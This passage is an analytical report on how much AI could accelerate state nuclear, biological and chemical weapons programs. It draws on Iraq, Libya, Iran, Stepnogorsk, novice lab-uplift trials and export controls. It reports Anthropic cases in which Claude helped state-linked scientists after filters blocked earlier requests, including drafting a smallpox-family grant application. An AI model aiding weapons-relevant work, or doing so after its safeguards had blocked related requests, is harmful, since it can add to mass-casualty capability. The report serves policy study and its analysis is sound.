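Iraq's main effort used electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used at the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge during World War II and given up for large-scale enrichment afterward. UN inspectors uncovered the program after the 1991 Gulf War and also found plans for an explosive device. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that Iraq had committed $5 billion to $10 billion in equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991, with some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They thought the separation factory had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

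Iraq was designing a weapon but lacked the uranium to make one. The IAEA's conclusions, as reproduced by the Acronym Institute, support this. Iraq had made industrial quantities of feed for electromagnetic separation, but the agency found no sign that it had produced centrifuge feed beyond laboratory scale or succeeded in making a weapon.

Even small accelerations can matter. The Iraqi effort fell 18 to 30 months short, which is 15 to 25% of a ten-year program. If it had moved that much faster, Saddam might have had the material for a bomb before the war that ended the program. AI help on this scale would be a modest speedup by Amdahl's formula. The estimate assumes that the factory would have worked roughly as planned, and first plants often don't. If it hadn't, troubleshooting would have been worth even more.

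#### Libya's purchases

Libya tried to avoid the difficult steps by buying centrifuges, centrifuge parts and weapon drawings from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It gave up its weapons program in December 2003 without having built a bomb or produced the uranium for one.

The drawings are the closest parallel in this history to an AI model providing a design. They didn't help Libya because it had no fissile material to put in the weapon. A shortage of parts only partly explains why Libya never built a working centrifuge plant, since it had acquired a good deal of hardware. It also needed engineers who could assemble and test the machines, managers who could hear bad news, and a government able to keep such people at work for years.

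Braut-Hegghammer added a simpler explanation in a talk summarized by VCDNP, the Vienna Center that published Bajema and Zarka's study. She argued that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi had made the bomb his top priority. This makes both cases weaker evidence about what a determined state could do.

#### How far the two accounts conflict

Kemp accepts that organizations can fail, and Braut-Hegghammer doesn't claim that centrifuges are beyond a well-run state. They disagree about how often organizational failure matters. Kemp expects it to stop only a small subset of future programs. However, his sample includes rich, well-organized countries that had no pressing reason to build a bomb, and he says the hard cases are isolated states such as North Korea and Iran. If the governments that most want a weapon also tend to damage their own institutions, organizational failure will be more common among them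 than among states in general. It is still far from certain, since North Korea is highly personalist and has nuclear weapons.

It is still unclear whether AI can make up for a weak organization. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) note that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery expects states to struggle to bring new technologies into nuclear programs. Earlier technologies disappointed because they were complex, they required tacit knowledge, and the institutions using them were weak. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is general-purpose and commercial, so a state will already have people who use it well. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of a military drone force.

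The comparison supports their point about skills but helps less with Libya's problem, since Ukraine's drone racers joined a state that wanted to use what they knew and was fighting for its survival. An AI adviser could probably have told Libyan managers what to do with their crates of parts, and perhaps replaced some of the experts they couldn't hire, but it could not have made Gaddafi stop dismantling ministries. In a fragmented program like Iraq's, where one group may hide its failures from another, AI would also work from unreliable records unless somebody had the authority to correct them.

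### Proposals for AI in enrichment

He and Degtyarev make the fullest published case that AI could improve the production of nuclear material. They describe three kinds of use. Anomaly detection learns a machine's normal behavior from data and raises an alarm when new data deviate from it. Automated optimization adjusts process settings or part designs to improve results. Automated discovery would look for something new, such as a better way to separate isotopes.

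The evidence for each is uneven. Most of their working examples of detection and optimization come from other industries, including work on pumps, computer chips, diesel engines and airline schedules. They cite at least one earlier attempt, from 2002, to optimize a component of an enrichment centrifuge, so the idea predates the current excitement about AI. They found few applications ready for use in nuclear science discovery. The laser program shows how much work would remain after a discovery.

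Together, these proposals could increase an existing plant's output and reduce its breakdowns and costs, but none would give a state its first plant. The specialists in Bajema and Zarka's survey saw some promise in using AI to troubleshoot enrichment, but named the complexity of the process and a lack of data as constraints.

He and Degtyarev also stress data. They recommend that governments control the transfer of plant data and computing infrastructure, since they regard the algorithms as impossible to control. A fault detector needs a record of normal operation before it can recognize a fault. A state starting its first machines has very little of this data and can get more only by running the machines and breaking some. This kind of help therefore grows as the plant matures, while a newcomer's worst problems come at the beginning.

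That objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, when He and Degtyarev were writing mostly about systems trained for a single task. Allison and Herzog point out that no company has a commercial reason to build an AI model for a nuclear program, but every leading company wants its language models to be good at mathematics, coding and science in general. A nuclear program can use those models without training its own. Allison and Herzog suggest that such models could guide decisions about enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, and that 3D printing might help a state make parts it cannot import. These are forecasts, and neither they nor He and Degtyarev measured how much time AI would save a real enrichment program.

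#### A civilian test in the United States

Some early evidence comes from Centrus Energy, a civilian company that enriches uranium in Ohio. In late January 2026, it started using AI software from the American firm Palantir to help with a large expansion. By March 12, the two companies had identified nearly $300 million in potential savings, according to Centrus Energy's *Centrus Partners with Palantir to Drive Cost Savings and Unlock Operational Efficiencies* (2026). They were applying the software to engineering, manufacturing, supply chains, project control and regulatory paperwork, and expected it to shorten manufacturing and bring new capacity into service sooner.

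These are savings Centrus hopes to make, described in a press release meant to please investors. Centrus calls the expansion a multi-billion-dollar project, so even if it achieves all the savings, they come to at most 15% of the cost if the total is $2 billion, and less if it is larger. The sources of the savings are more informative than the amount, because much of the work on Centrus's list is coordination and planning, which people would overlook if they considered only the physical side of enrichment.

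Centrus began manufacturing the centrifuges in December 2025 and did not expect the first new capacity until 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note*. If that capacity comes into service well before then, the project will provide one of the few real measurements of how AI affects an enrichment timetable, although extra money or an easier license could also explain the earlier date.

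The American government's own effort has been slower still. A team at Oak Ridge has been developing centrifuges for nearly a decade to give the government a domestic supply of enriched uranium for defense, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *DUECE to restore US uranium enrichment capability*. The factory meant to make the centrifuges opened only in January 2026. Its owner, BWX Technologies, has a $1.5 billion contract that includes a pilot plant, according to Nuclear News' *BWXT’s Centrifuge Manufacturing Development Facility opens in Oak Ridge* (2026).

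The United States has the leading AI companies, a large budget and eighty years of experience, yet it still needs years to restore an enrichment industry it once had. This is decent evidence that good advice doesn't make enrichment quick. It is weaker evidence about the shortest time a weapons program would need, because American builders have to satisfy regulators and commercial customers, they want efficient machines that will last for decades, and Centrus is planning to supply power reactors. A government content with one bomb's worth of uranium a year could accept a small plant with mediocre machines.

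### Iran's stock and its damaged plants

Iran is the current case in which the material limit matters most. It has lost most of its known enrichment capacity, but probably not the uranium it had already enriched. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking the country again on February 28, 2026. Iran says its nuclear program is peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003.

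The IAEA estimated in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 4, 2026) that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the first strikes began. Most of it was enriched to low levels, but 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. If all 440.9 kg was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This fits agency head Rafael Grossi's warning that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

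The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which describes a confidential IAEA report of November 13. Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing started. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day of the first attack, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says this plant was also attacked.

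The plutonium route is also in poor condition. The June report lists damage to an unfinished heavy water reactor at Khondab and severe damage to the plant that was to supply its heavy water. The IAEA could not confirm whether any work related to reprocessing was under way.

Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where its enriched uranium is now. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, and Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in November that talks about monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* said that the stock of uranium enriched to 60% had probably survived the 2025 strikes, and that Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report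 says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February 2026, shortly before the second round of attacks, that the IAEA and Western powers believed most of the stock was intact.

The stock of 60% enriched uranium matters more than the gap between 60% and 90% suggests. Calculated with the value function, well over nine-tenths of the separative work needed for weapons grade is done by the time uranium reaches 60%. The first part of enrichment takes the most work because the plant has to process a large mass of uranium-238 to concentrate the little uranium-235 in it. The material stays enriched wherever it is stored, even after the machines that enriched it are gone.

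Iran therefore needs a much smaller plant to finish than it needed to get this far. Faster thinking may cut a larger share of Iran's remaining time than of a beginner's, as it may for a state whose civilian industry has already done much of the physical work.

Even so, the remaining physical obstacles are serious. The attacks also hit the plants that convert uranium from one chemical form to another. The IAEA has not been able to monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it does not know how many centrifuges are left. Satellites can detect anyone digging out a tunnel or moving containers at Isfahan, and by February 2026 they had already recorded regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. Iranian engineers still know how to build an enrichment industry, but a foreign air force can destroy the next plant much faster than they can build it, with or without AI.

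## Producing and handling pathogens

Material is a much weaker limit on biological weapons programs than on nuclear ones. Pathogens reproduce, so a biological program can start again from a surviving sample, while a country that loses its enrichment plants has to rebuild them before it can enrich more uranium. The disagreement about how much AI could help is mostly about how hard it is to learn to work with living organisms.

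### Material that grows and spoils

Governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but most pathogens occur in nature. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast and concludes that skill is one of the main barriers for a novice. A few agents are scarce, such as the smallpox virus, which no longer circulates and is officially held by only two laboratories. But once a program has a sample, ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold, with no counterpart to the separative work that every kilogram of enriched uranium requires.

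Growth also causes much of the difficulty in working with pathogens. Chemists can usually ignore a trace of contamination, but biological contaminants multiply. Olvera notes in *Tacit Knowledge* that a single stray bacterium can overwhelm a culture within hours. Pathogens can die, or lose the properties the program wanted, when staff store, move or grow them in larger quantities. They can also infect the staff, so the work requires containment laboratories.

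Even the largest biological weapons programs struggled to produce and handle pathogens. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union. She writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that both countries at times faced contamination they could not overcome, and that some of their agents failed partway through development.

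Some of the time this work takes is close to fixed. Bacteria grow only as fast as their biology allows, and researchers studying an illness in animals have to wait for it to develop. More skilled staff can reduce other limits, such as spoiled batches, unstable products and processes that work in one building but not in another.

With an agent that doesn't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, the harm depends on how much a program can produce and disperse. A contagious agent spreads from the people it infects, so production capacity no longer caps the harm. However, a state cannot choose where an outbreak stops, and its own troops and citizens may fall ill. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, think COVID-19 has probably made large-scale release of contagious pathogens even less attractive. Producing more of an agent does not make its spread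 easier to control, but this risk will deter only a government that cares about the consequences.

### Two dozen programs and few effective weapons

Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries that have organized biological weapons programs since the beginning of the twentieth century. At most ten had active programs at the same time, in the late 1970s. Most programs had fewer than 100 people and never possessed an effective weapon. The Soviet program, by contrast, employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means to spread agents on a large scale.

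Even the Soviet and American programs got little for their money. The Soviet Union invested an estimated $35 billion, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. The United States spent about $700 million over 27 years and ended up with a small arsenal based on half a dozen agents.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is that biological weapons are very hard to make. Cross and Carus put more weight on demand, arguing that governments saw little military use for the weapons and so found them easy to give up. Most programs since the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services interested in assassination. A service that wants to poison one person has no reason to build a factory, so the lack of one is weak evidence that it could not have built one.

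AI might help a good deal if governments tried to build biological weapons and failed because they lacked expertise. If they stayed away because the weapons seemed useless, easier access to expertise will not bring many of them back. Both explanations may be true of different countries, and the small programs are weak evidence of what a determined state could achieve.

The historical record is also incomplete. Cross and Carus point out that Western governments seem to have had no idea how extensive Japan's wartime program was, and that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet one. The US government said in April 2025 that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs. Very little is public about how well those programs work, though they matter more to the question of AI than programs that ended decades ago.

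### Tacit knowledge and the move to Stepnogorsk

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases her case on tacit knowledge. She argues that this practical skill exists in several places and that a program needs all of them.

Personal knowledge is what an individual builds up over years. Some of it is unconscious, so a scientist may not realize that the way they handle a sample makes the experiment work. A colleague can pick up such habits only by working alongside that person for a long time. Communal knowledge is spread across a team. No member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organizational knowledge lies in an institution's habits and division of work, which can help people pass on what they have learned or prevent them from doing so.

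Her best-known example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it, and the Soviet government then sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The staff there received extensive protocols and samples of the agent, but took five years to produce the weapon. They could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after a team from the Russian institute came to work with them. They then spent three more years on experiments and tests to adapt the process to their own equipment, skills and local conditions, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

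In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, recruited excellent virologists. They still needed about five years to acquire the expertise for weapons work, even with trainers from another weapons facility. American weapons scientists, who started without any such expertise but could draw on leading universities, told her they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough about their agents to use them as weapons.

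What people learn about one agent may be of little use with another. Experience with anthrax does not help much with plague, for example, so a program that switches agents loses much of what it has learned. Secrecy slows learning further, because a covert program tends to divide its staff into groups that know little about each other's work and so can't learn from one another.

Reviewers in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, praised the interviews behind *Barriers to Bioweapons*. The interviewees were recalling events from decades earlier and may have overestimated how special their skills were. But when Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former Soviet and American weapons scientists whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, they first said it would be easy. After she asked them to go through every stage, they concluded that it would be much harder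 than they had thought. Her questions may have steered them toward that answer, but they also made them consider stages outside their specialty.

### The reply from RAND

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organization RAND on December 31, 2025, Brent and McKelvey argue that people put far too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier. They warn that safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security.

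*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay about the RAND paper, explains Brent and McKelvey's argument. They break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities, such as choosing between alternatives or finding out why a step failed. An AI model may be able to give guidance on each of these in words, and a skill put into words is no longer tacit.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist, who had no real scientific training but learned enough chemistry from the internet to build a bomb. His notes show that he couldn't simply follow instructions and repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. They also tested three AI models from 2024 and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users.

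Breivik's case is good evidence that a persistent person can sometimes do difficult technical work without a teacher. It does not show how often this happens, because Brent and McKelvey chose someone who had succeeded. His materials were dangerous but not alive, so they could not mutate or be overrun by other organisms. He also needed only one bomb, whereas a state program has to produce the same result repeatedly and in quantity. Accurate instructions from an AI model do not show that a person can carry them out.

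Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to how this kind of argument defines tacit knowledge. In her view, the definition covers only what people can express if they try, so it leaves out habits that scientists don't know they have and knowledge that a team holds only collectively. She adds that a beginner can't tell when an AI model's advice is wrong. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, but they would still have to check its suggestions in the laboratory.

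One of her own examples partly supports both sides. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements on sapphire that Western physicists thought were too good to be true. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of its scientists showed a British laboratory the trick, which was to grease a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The trick can be stated in one sentence, so an AI model that knew it could have passed it on. But even after watching it work, the British scientists needed about a year to reproduce the results.

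The tacit knowledge argument can be hard to disprove, because an analyst can attribute a program's failure to a lack of tacit knowledge and its success to having enough. The argument is more useful when it leads to predictions, such as how far people can get without a teacher or how much time good advice would save.

### How much of the five years was a lack of advice?

Stepnogorsk provides a rough estimate of how much time advice might save. If the three years of adaptation were part of the five, as seems likely, the other two went to finding and filling the gaps in the staff's knowledge. If an AI system could have done everything the visiting team did, starting on the first day, production would have taken three years instead of five.

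An AI system would find this difficult. The visitors had developed this particular weapon, and their knowledge was secret, so a model trained on public text would not have it. Training the model on the government's records would help only partly, because the records would omit whatever the designers had never written down. Models are more likely to know the general skills that thousands of civilian laboratories practice and discuss.

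Good advice might also have shortened the three years of adaptation by sparing the staff some failed runs. They still had to run experiments, because nobody could have known in advance exactly how the process would behave at the new site. If a third of the experiments were avoidable and the rest took as long as before, adaptation would have taken two years instead of three. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not give the actual share, and it may be impossible to find out.

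On these assumptions, AI could have cut the five years to as little as two or barely shortened them, depending on how well it replaced the visitors and how many failed experiments it prevented. Either way, Stepnogorsk would still have needed to run experiments. The case therefore supports the claim that advice cannot replace laboratory work, but it does not show that advice would have made little difference.

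A state without experienced colleagues could gain more from AI help. Vector's staff needed about five years with trainers, while the Americans, who had none, needed about twenty. Other differences may explain part of this 15-year gap, because the two programs began decades apart and the scientists were describing somewhat different achievements. But if trainers account for even a third of the gap, they saved about five years, and an AI system that could do part of their job might save some of that time.

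### What beginners did in the laboratory

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures without a teacher, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign that AI helped. But all the participants did surprisingly well, and the company took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people believe.

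Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

By far the largest trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also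 use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Both groups received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

| Trial and task | Participants | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues: protein, first attempt | 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues: protein, after two attempts | 10 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
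| Hong and colleagues: all three core tasks | 153 | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 153 | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The Los Alamos results are consistent with a benefit from AI, but with five people in each group, one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Experts also gave hints to participants who got stuck. While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound. Volunteers found it distracting, and its instructions often included pressing red buttons on equipment that had none. That problem seemed to go away with the o1 model, though some people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

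In the Active Site trial, AI made no measurable difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Its clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates on that task narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant when the researchers counted only the people who had attended nearly every session.

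Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit anything from a moderate disadvantage to more than twice the success rate. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

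So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had expected 12% and 27%. Given the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

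These results offer some support to both sides of the tacit knowledge dispute. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow human cells without a teacher, although specialists had expected that task to depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor. This fits Brent and McKelvey's view that the barrier is lower than many assume. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though the organizers supplied a working laboratory and the materials.

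The trial also suggests that AI can help with physical work as well as thinking. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a hands-on task with plenty of published instructions. It was less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so this finding may already be out of date. Participants in both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of it.

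AI helps people much more with tasks they can do at a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes experts, on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the Active Site trial could use o3 and still mostly failed, so high scores on such questions are a poor guide to what a beginner will achieve in a laboratory.

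Even a large benefit in the laboratory might not raise the overall danger by the same amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made people five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is only a judgment, but it reflects the many other steps an attacker would have to complete.

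### From beginners to state laboratories

A state's staff would already know how to grow cells, the task on which AI helped beginners most. But experts can also make better use of AI's answers. Hong and colleagues suggest this may explain why their trial's results look weaker than the successes reported when AI systems worked with trained researchers.

The trials also left out most of what delayed Stepnogorsk. Participants worked alone for a few days or weeks, on a small scale and with harmless organisms. They didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, move a process to another site or keep the work secret. Trials with individual beginners cannot show whether a program that employs hundreds of people for years would gain from AI in coordinating teams and recording what they learn, or whether the program's divisions and secrecy would cancel out the benefit.

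A better test would give experienced biologists an unfamiliar laboratory process to transfer to a new site, with and without AI, and count how many runs failed before one succeeded. Apparently nobody has published such a trial. It would cost far more than testing novices, and the organizers would have to choose a process that is harmless but still difficult enough.

So far, the evidence on how AI helps experts comes mainly from planning and computer work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that expert users can test and refine far more designs with AI agents than they could before. This extends what a skilled team can design, but it also gives the laboratory more candidates to test, so physical work may limit progress more unless automated laboratories can increase capacity. AI helps most if it can reject bad designs before anyone spends months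 on them.

AI developers have also become less confident that their models would be of little help to experts. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models.

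### Five cases from Anthropic's records

The same document describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development but could also serve medicine or public health. Most of the cases had some connection to a state. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions or claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

Most of what the scientists wanted was planning, writing and computation:

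- **A mosquito-borne virus.** Civilian researchers sought help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked those requests, but Claude later helped edit some of the project's research documents.
- **Bird flu.** A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about study plans, data analysis, the choice of experiments and the wording of results. The project was at a very early stage.
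- **The virus family that includes smallpox.** Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour, including the main hypothesis, the design of the experiments and the statistical plans.
- **Venoms.** A researcher in a state-supported program built a catalog of venom molecules and software for designing new ones. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines.
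- **Toxins.** A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research program, and wrote its quarterly progress reports with Claude.

In the bird flu case, the researcher had used some of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be "primarily clerical". Claude contributed more to the smallpox-family application, supplying scientific ideas as well as prose. The application took an hour to write, when it might otherwise have taken a research group weeks, but this did not shorten any of the experiments it proposed.

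These cases are weak evidence about how much AI can help with physical work. Anthropic sees what people type and upload, so planning, writing and computation are bound to dominate its records. A scientist who follows Claude's advice in the lab and gets a better result may never report it. Outsiders also can't check the company's interpretation, because it withheld the details that would identify the scientists or their research.

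Intent is even harder to judge. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons organization Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist who believed this would write much the same messages as any other scientist. It is just as easy to mistake peaceful research for weapons work, since most research on dangerous viruses has peaceful aims. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

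Anthropic concludes from the cases that state-linked scientists want leading American models for research with possible military uses, and will go to some trouble to get them. It does not consider the cases evidence that Claude is making biological threats imminent. The smallpox-family application described access to high-containment facilities, and the bird flu group probably had physical samples of the virus. Laboratories like these have already overcome some of the physical obstacles that would delay a newcomer.

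## Obtaining precursors and producing chemical agents

Chemical agents don't reproduce as pathogens do, so a program has to make every tonne it wants to use. The basic chemistry of the older agents has been public for decades. People who doubt that AI would help much therefore see supply as the main obstacle, because a state needs precursors, a plant that can process them and protection for its workers. How much these needs hold a state back depends mostly on what its chemical industry can already make.

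### Why armies needed tonnes

A tiny amount of nerve agent can kill a person, but most of what a shell or bomb releases drifts away, soaks into the ground or breaks down before it reaches anyone. Armies that planned to use chemical weapons therefore stocked them in bulk. According to *Drugs as Chemical Weapons*, the world had destroyed 70,548.6 tonnes, or 97.6% of declared stocks, by the end of 2020. This implies that states had declared about 72,000 tonnes.

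Making a tonne of agent usually takes more than a tonne of precursors, because some of the material ends up as waste. Many of the chemicals are corrosive, so ordinary pipes and reactors fail quickly. The plant also needs ventilation, protective equipment and waste treatment to keep its staff from being poisoned.

These limits don't apply to a government that wants to murder one exile, because it needs very little agent. Bajema and Zarka describe a shift in the aims of chemical programs from large-scale military use toward sabotage and targeted killing.

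### What the controls act on

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects its members' industries. The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, or schedules, by danger and civilian use.

| Schedule | What it covers | Main controls |
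|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and protection |
| 2 | Higher-risk chemicals with limited commercial uses | Governments declare the larger plants, inspectors visit them, and members generally may not trade these chemicals with countries outside the treaty |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Governments declare the larger producers, inspectors visit some of them, and buyers outside the treaty must give assurances about use |

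The ban covers any toxic chemical or precursor that a state intends for a weapon, whether or not the schedules list it.

Export controls work alongside the treaty. Since 1985, the members of the Australia Group, an informal association of governments, have coordinated their licensing of chemicals and equipment that a weapons program could use. A refused license can delay a program by months while it looks for another seller. AI might help the program conceal its purchases by buying through intermediaries.

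Licensing does not affect chemicals that a country makes and uses at home. For those, the treaty relies on declarations and inspections, which do not apply to a country that has never joined, such as North Korea.

### Iraq buys a program

Iraq's program began in 1971 with an army laboratory near Baghdad that made grams to kilograms of agent. By the end of 1974 a new institute under the security services was attempting tens of kilograms, and in 1975 Iraq started building four plants in the desert near Samarra, two of them for precursors. Construction stopped after the institute closed in 1978. United Nations inspectors recount this history in *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006). From their account, the early delay seems to have had more to do with organization than supply.

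The war with Iran gave Iraq a reason to build chemical weapons quickly. Iraq set up a large-scale program in 1981, and by the end of 1984 it had produced hundreds of tonnes of agent and supplied several thousand filled munitions to its forces. It could not yet make the precursors or the process equipment, so it bought them abroad in the name of a state pesticide company. The orders were plausible because Iraq did need pesticides. Dependence on foreign firms made the program vulnerable but does not seem to have slowed it much while those firms were willing to sell.

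Lack of knowledge was not much of an obstacle either. Iraqi chemists learned the basic technology from training abroad, conferences, patents and open publications, then worked out what those sources omitted, including how to scale up, through laboratory experiments. An AI adviser might have spared them some of those experiments. But Iraq went from starting a large program to making hundreds of tonnes of agent in four years at most, including construction, so there wasn't much time to save.

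Iraq declared that between 1981 and 1991 it made about 3,850 tonnes of agent and used more than 101,000 chemical munitions in combat. Inspectors could not fully verify these totals because most of the agent was gone and Iraq said it had destroyed the records.

Iraq had more trouble with the quality of its chemical agents than with the quantity. During the Iran-Iraq War, it never made agents good enough to stockpile. Afterward, it worked on agents that would last in storage, on the nerve agent VX, and on plants to make its own critical precursors. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the plant projects, so Iraq never became self-sufficient in precursors. These projects are the clearest example of supply limiting the program, since Iraq needed them only because it could not rely on foreign sellers.

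Iraq's VX program, by contrast, probably had problems that more precursor shipments would not have solved. Iraq eventually declared that it had made 60 tonnes of crucial VX precursors and acquired some 650 tonnes of others, yet had produced only 3.9 tonnes of VX. These figures are not conclusive, because some of the precursors may have been meant for later use, and a large stock is useless if one ingredient is missing. After the war, the inspectors also supervised the destruction of more than 3,000 tonnes of precursors of all kinds, not far short of the weight of agent that Iraq had made in the whole decade.

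### Syria's 1,300 tonnes

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under heavy international pressure and declared its weapons. According to Ynetnews, the OPCW said in 2014 that 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had left the country for destruction and that Syria's 12 former production facilities would be razed or sealed. The stockpile included mustard agent and raw materials for the nerve agent sarin, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Last of declared Syrian chemical weapons handed over*, and precursors for VX, according to Chemistry World's *Disposal of remaining weapon precursors in the US*.

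Syria had a much smaller chemical industry than the major powers, and the Australia Group had existed for 28 years when Syria declared its stockpile. Export controls may have made the stockpile slower and more expensive to build, but they did not prevent it. The published totals don't include dates of purchase or production, so they can't show how long the controls delayed Syria.

The removal of the stockpile is better evidence that material matters. Syria had taken years to accumulate the chemicals that ships removed in months, and no amount of expertise could have replaced them quickly. But the attacks continued, and international investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017 and several chlorine attacks. Chlorine has so many civilian uses that no treaty could keep it out of a country. A government willing to settle for smaller or cruder attacks can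 continue them after losing most of its supply.

The 2013 declaration was probably also incomplete. The OPCW restored the voting rights of Syria, now under a different government, in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). Two months later, it confirmed that Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). This work depends on continued funding, but Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has stopped paying to find and destroy chemical weapons.

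### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

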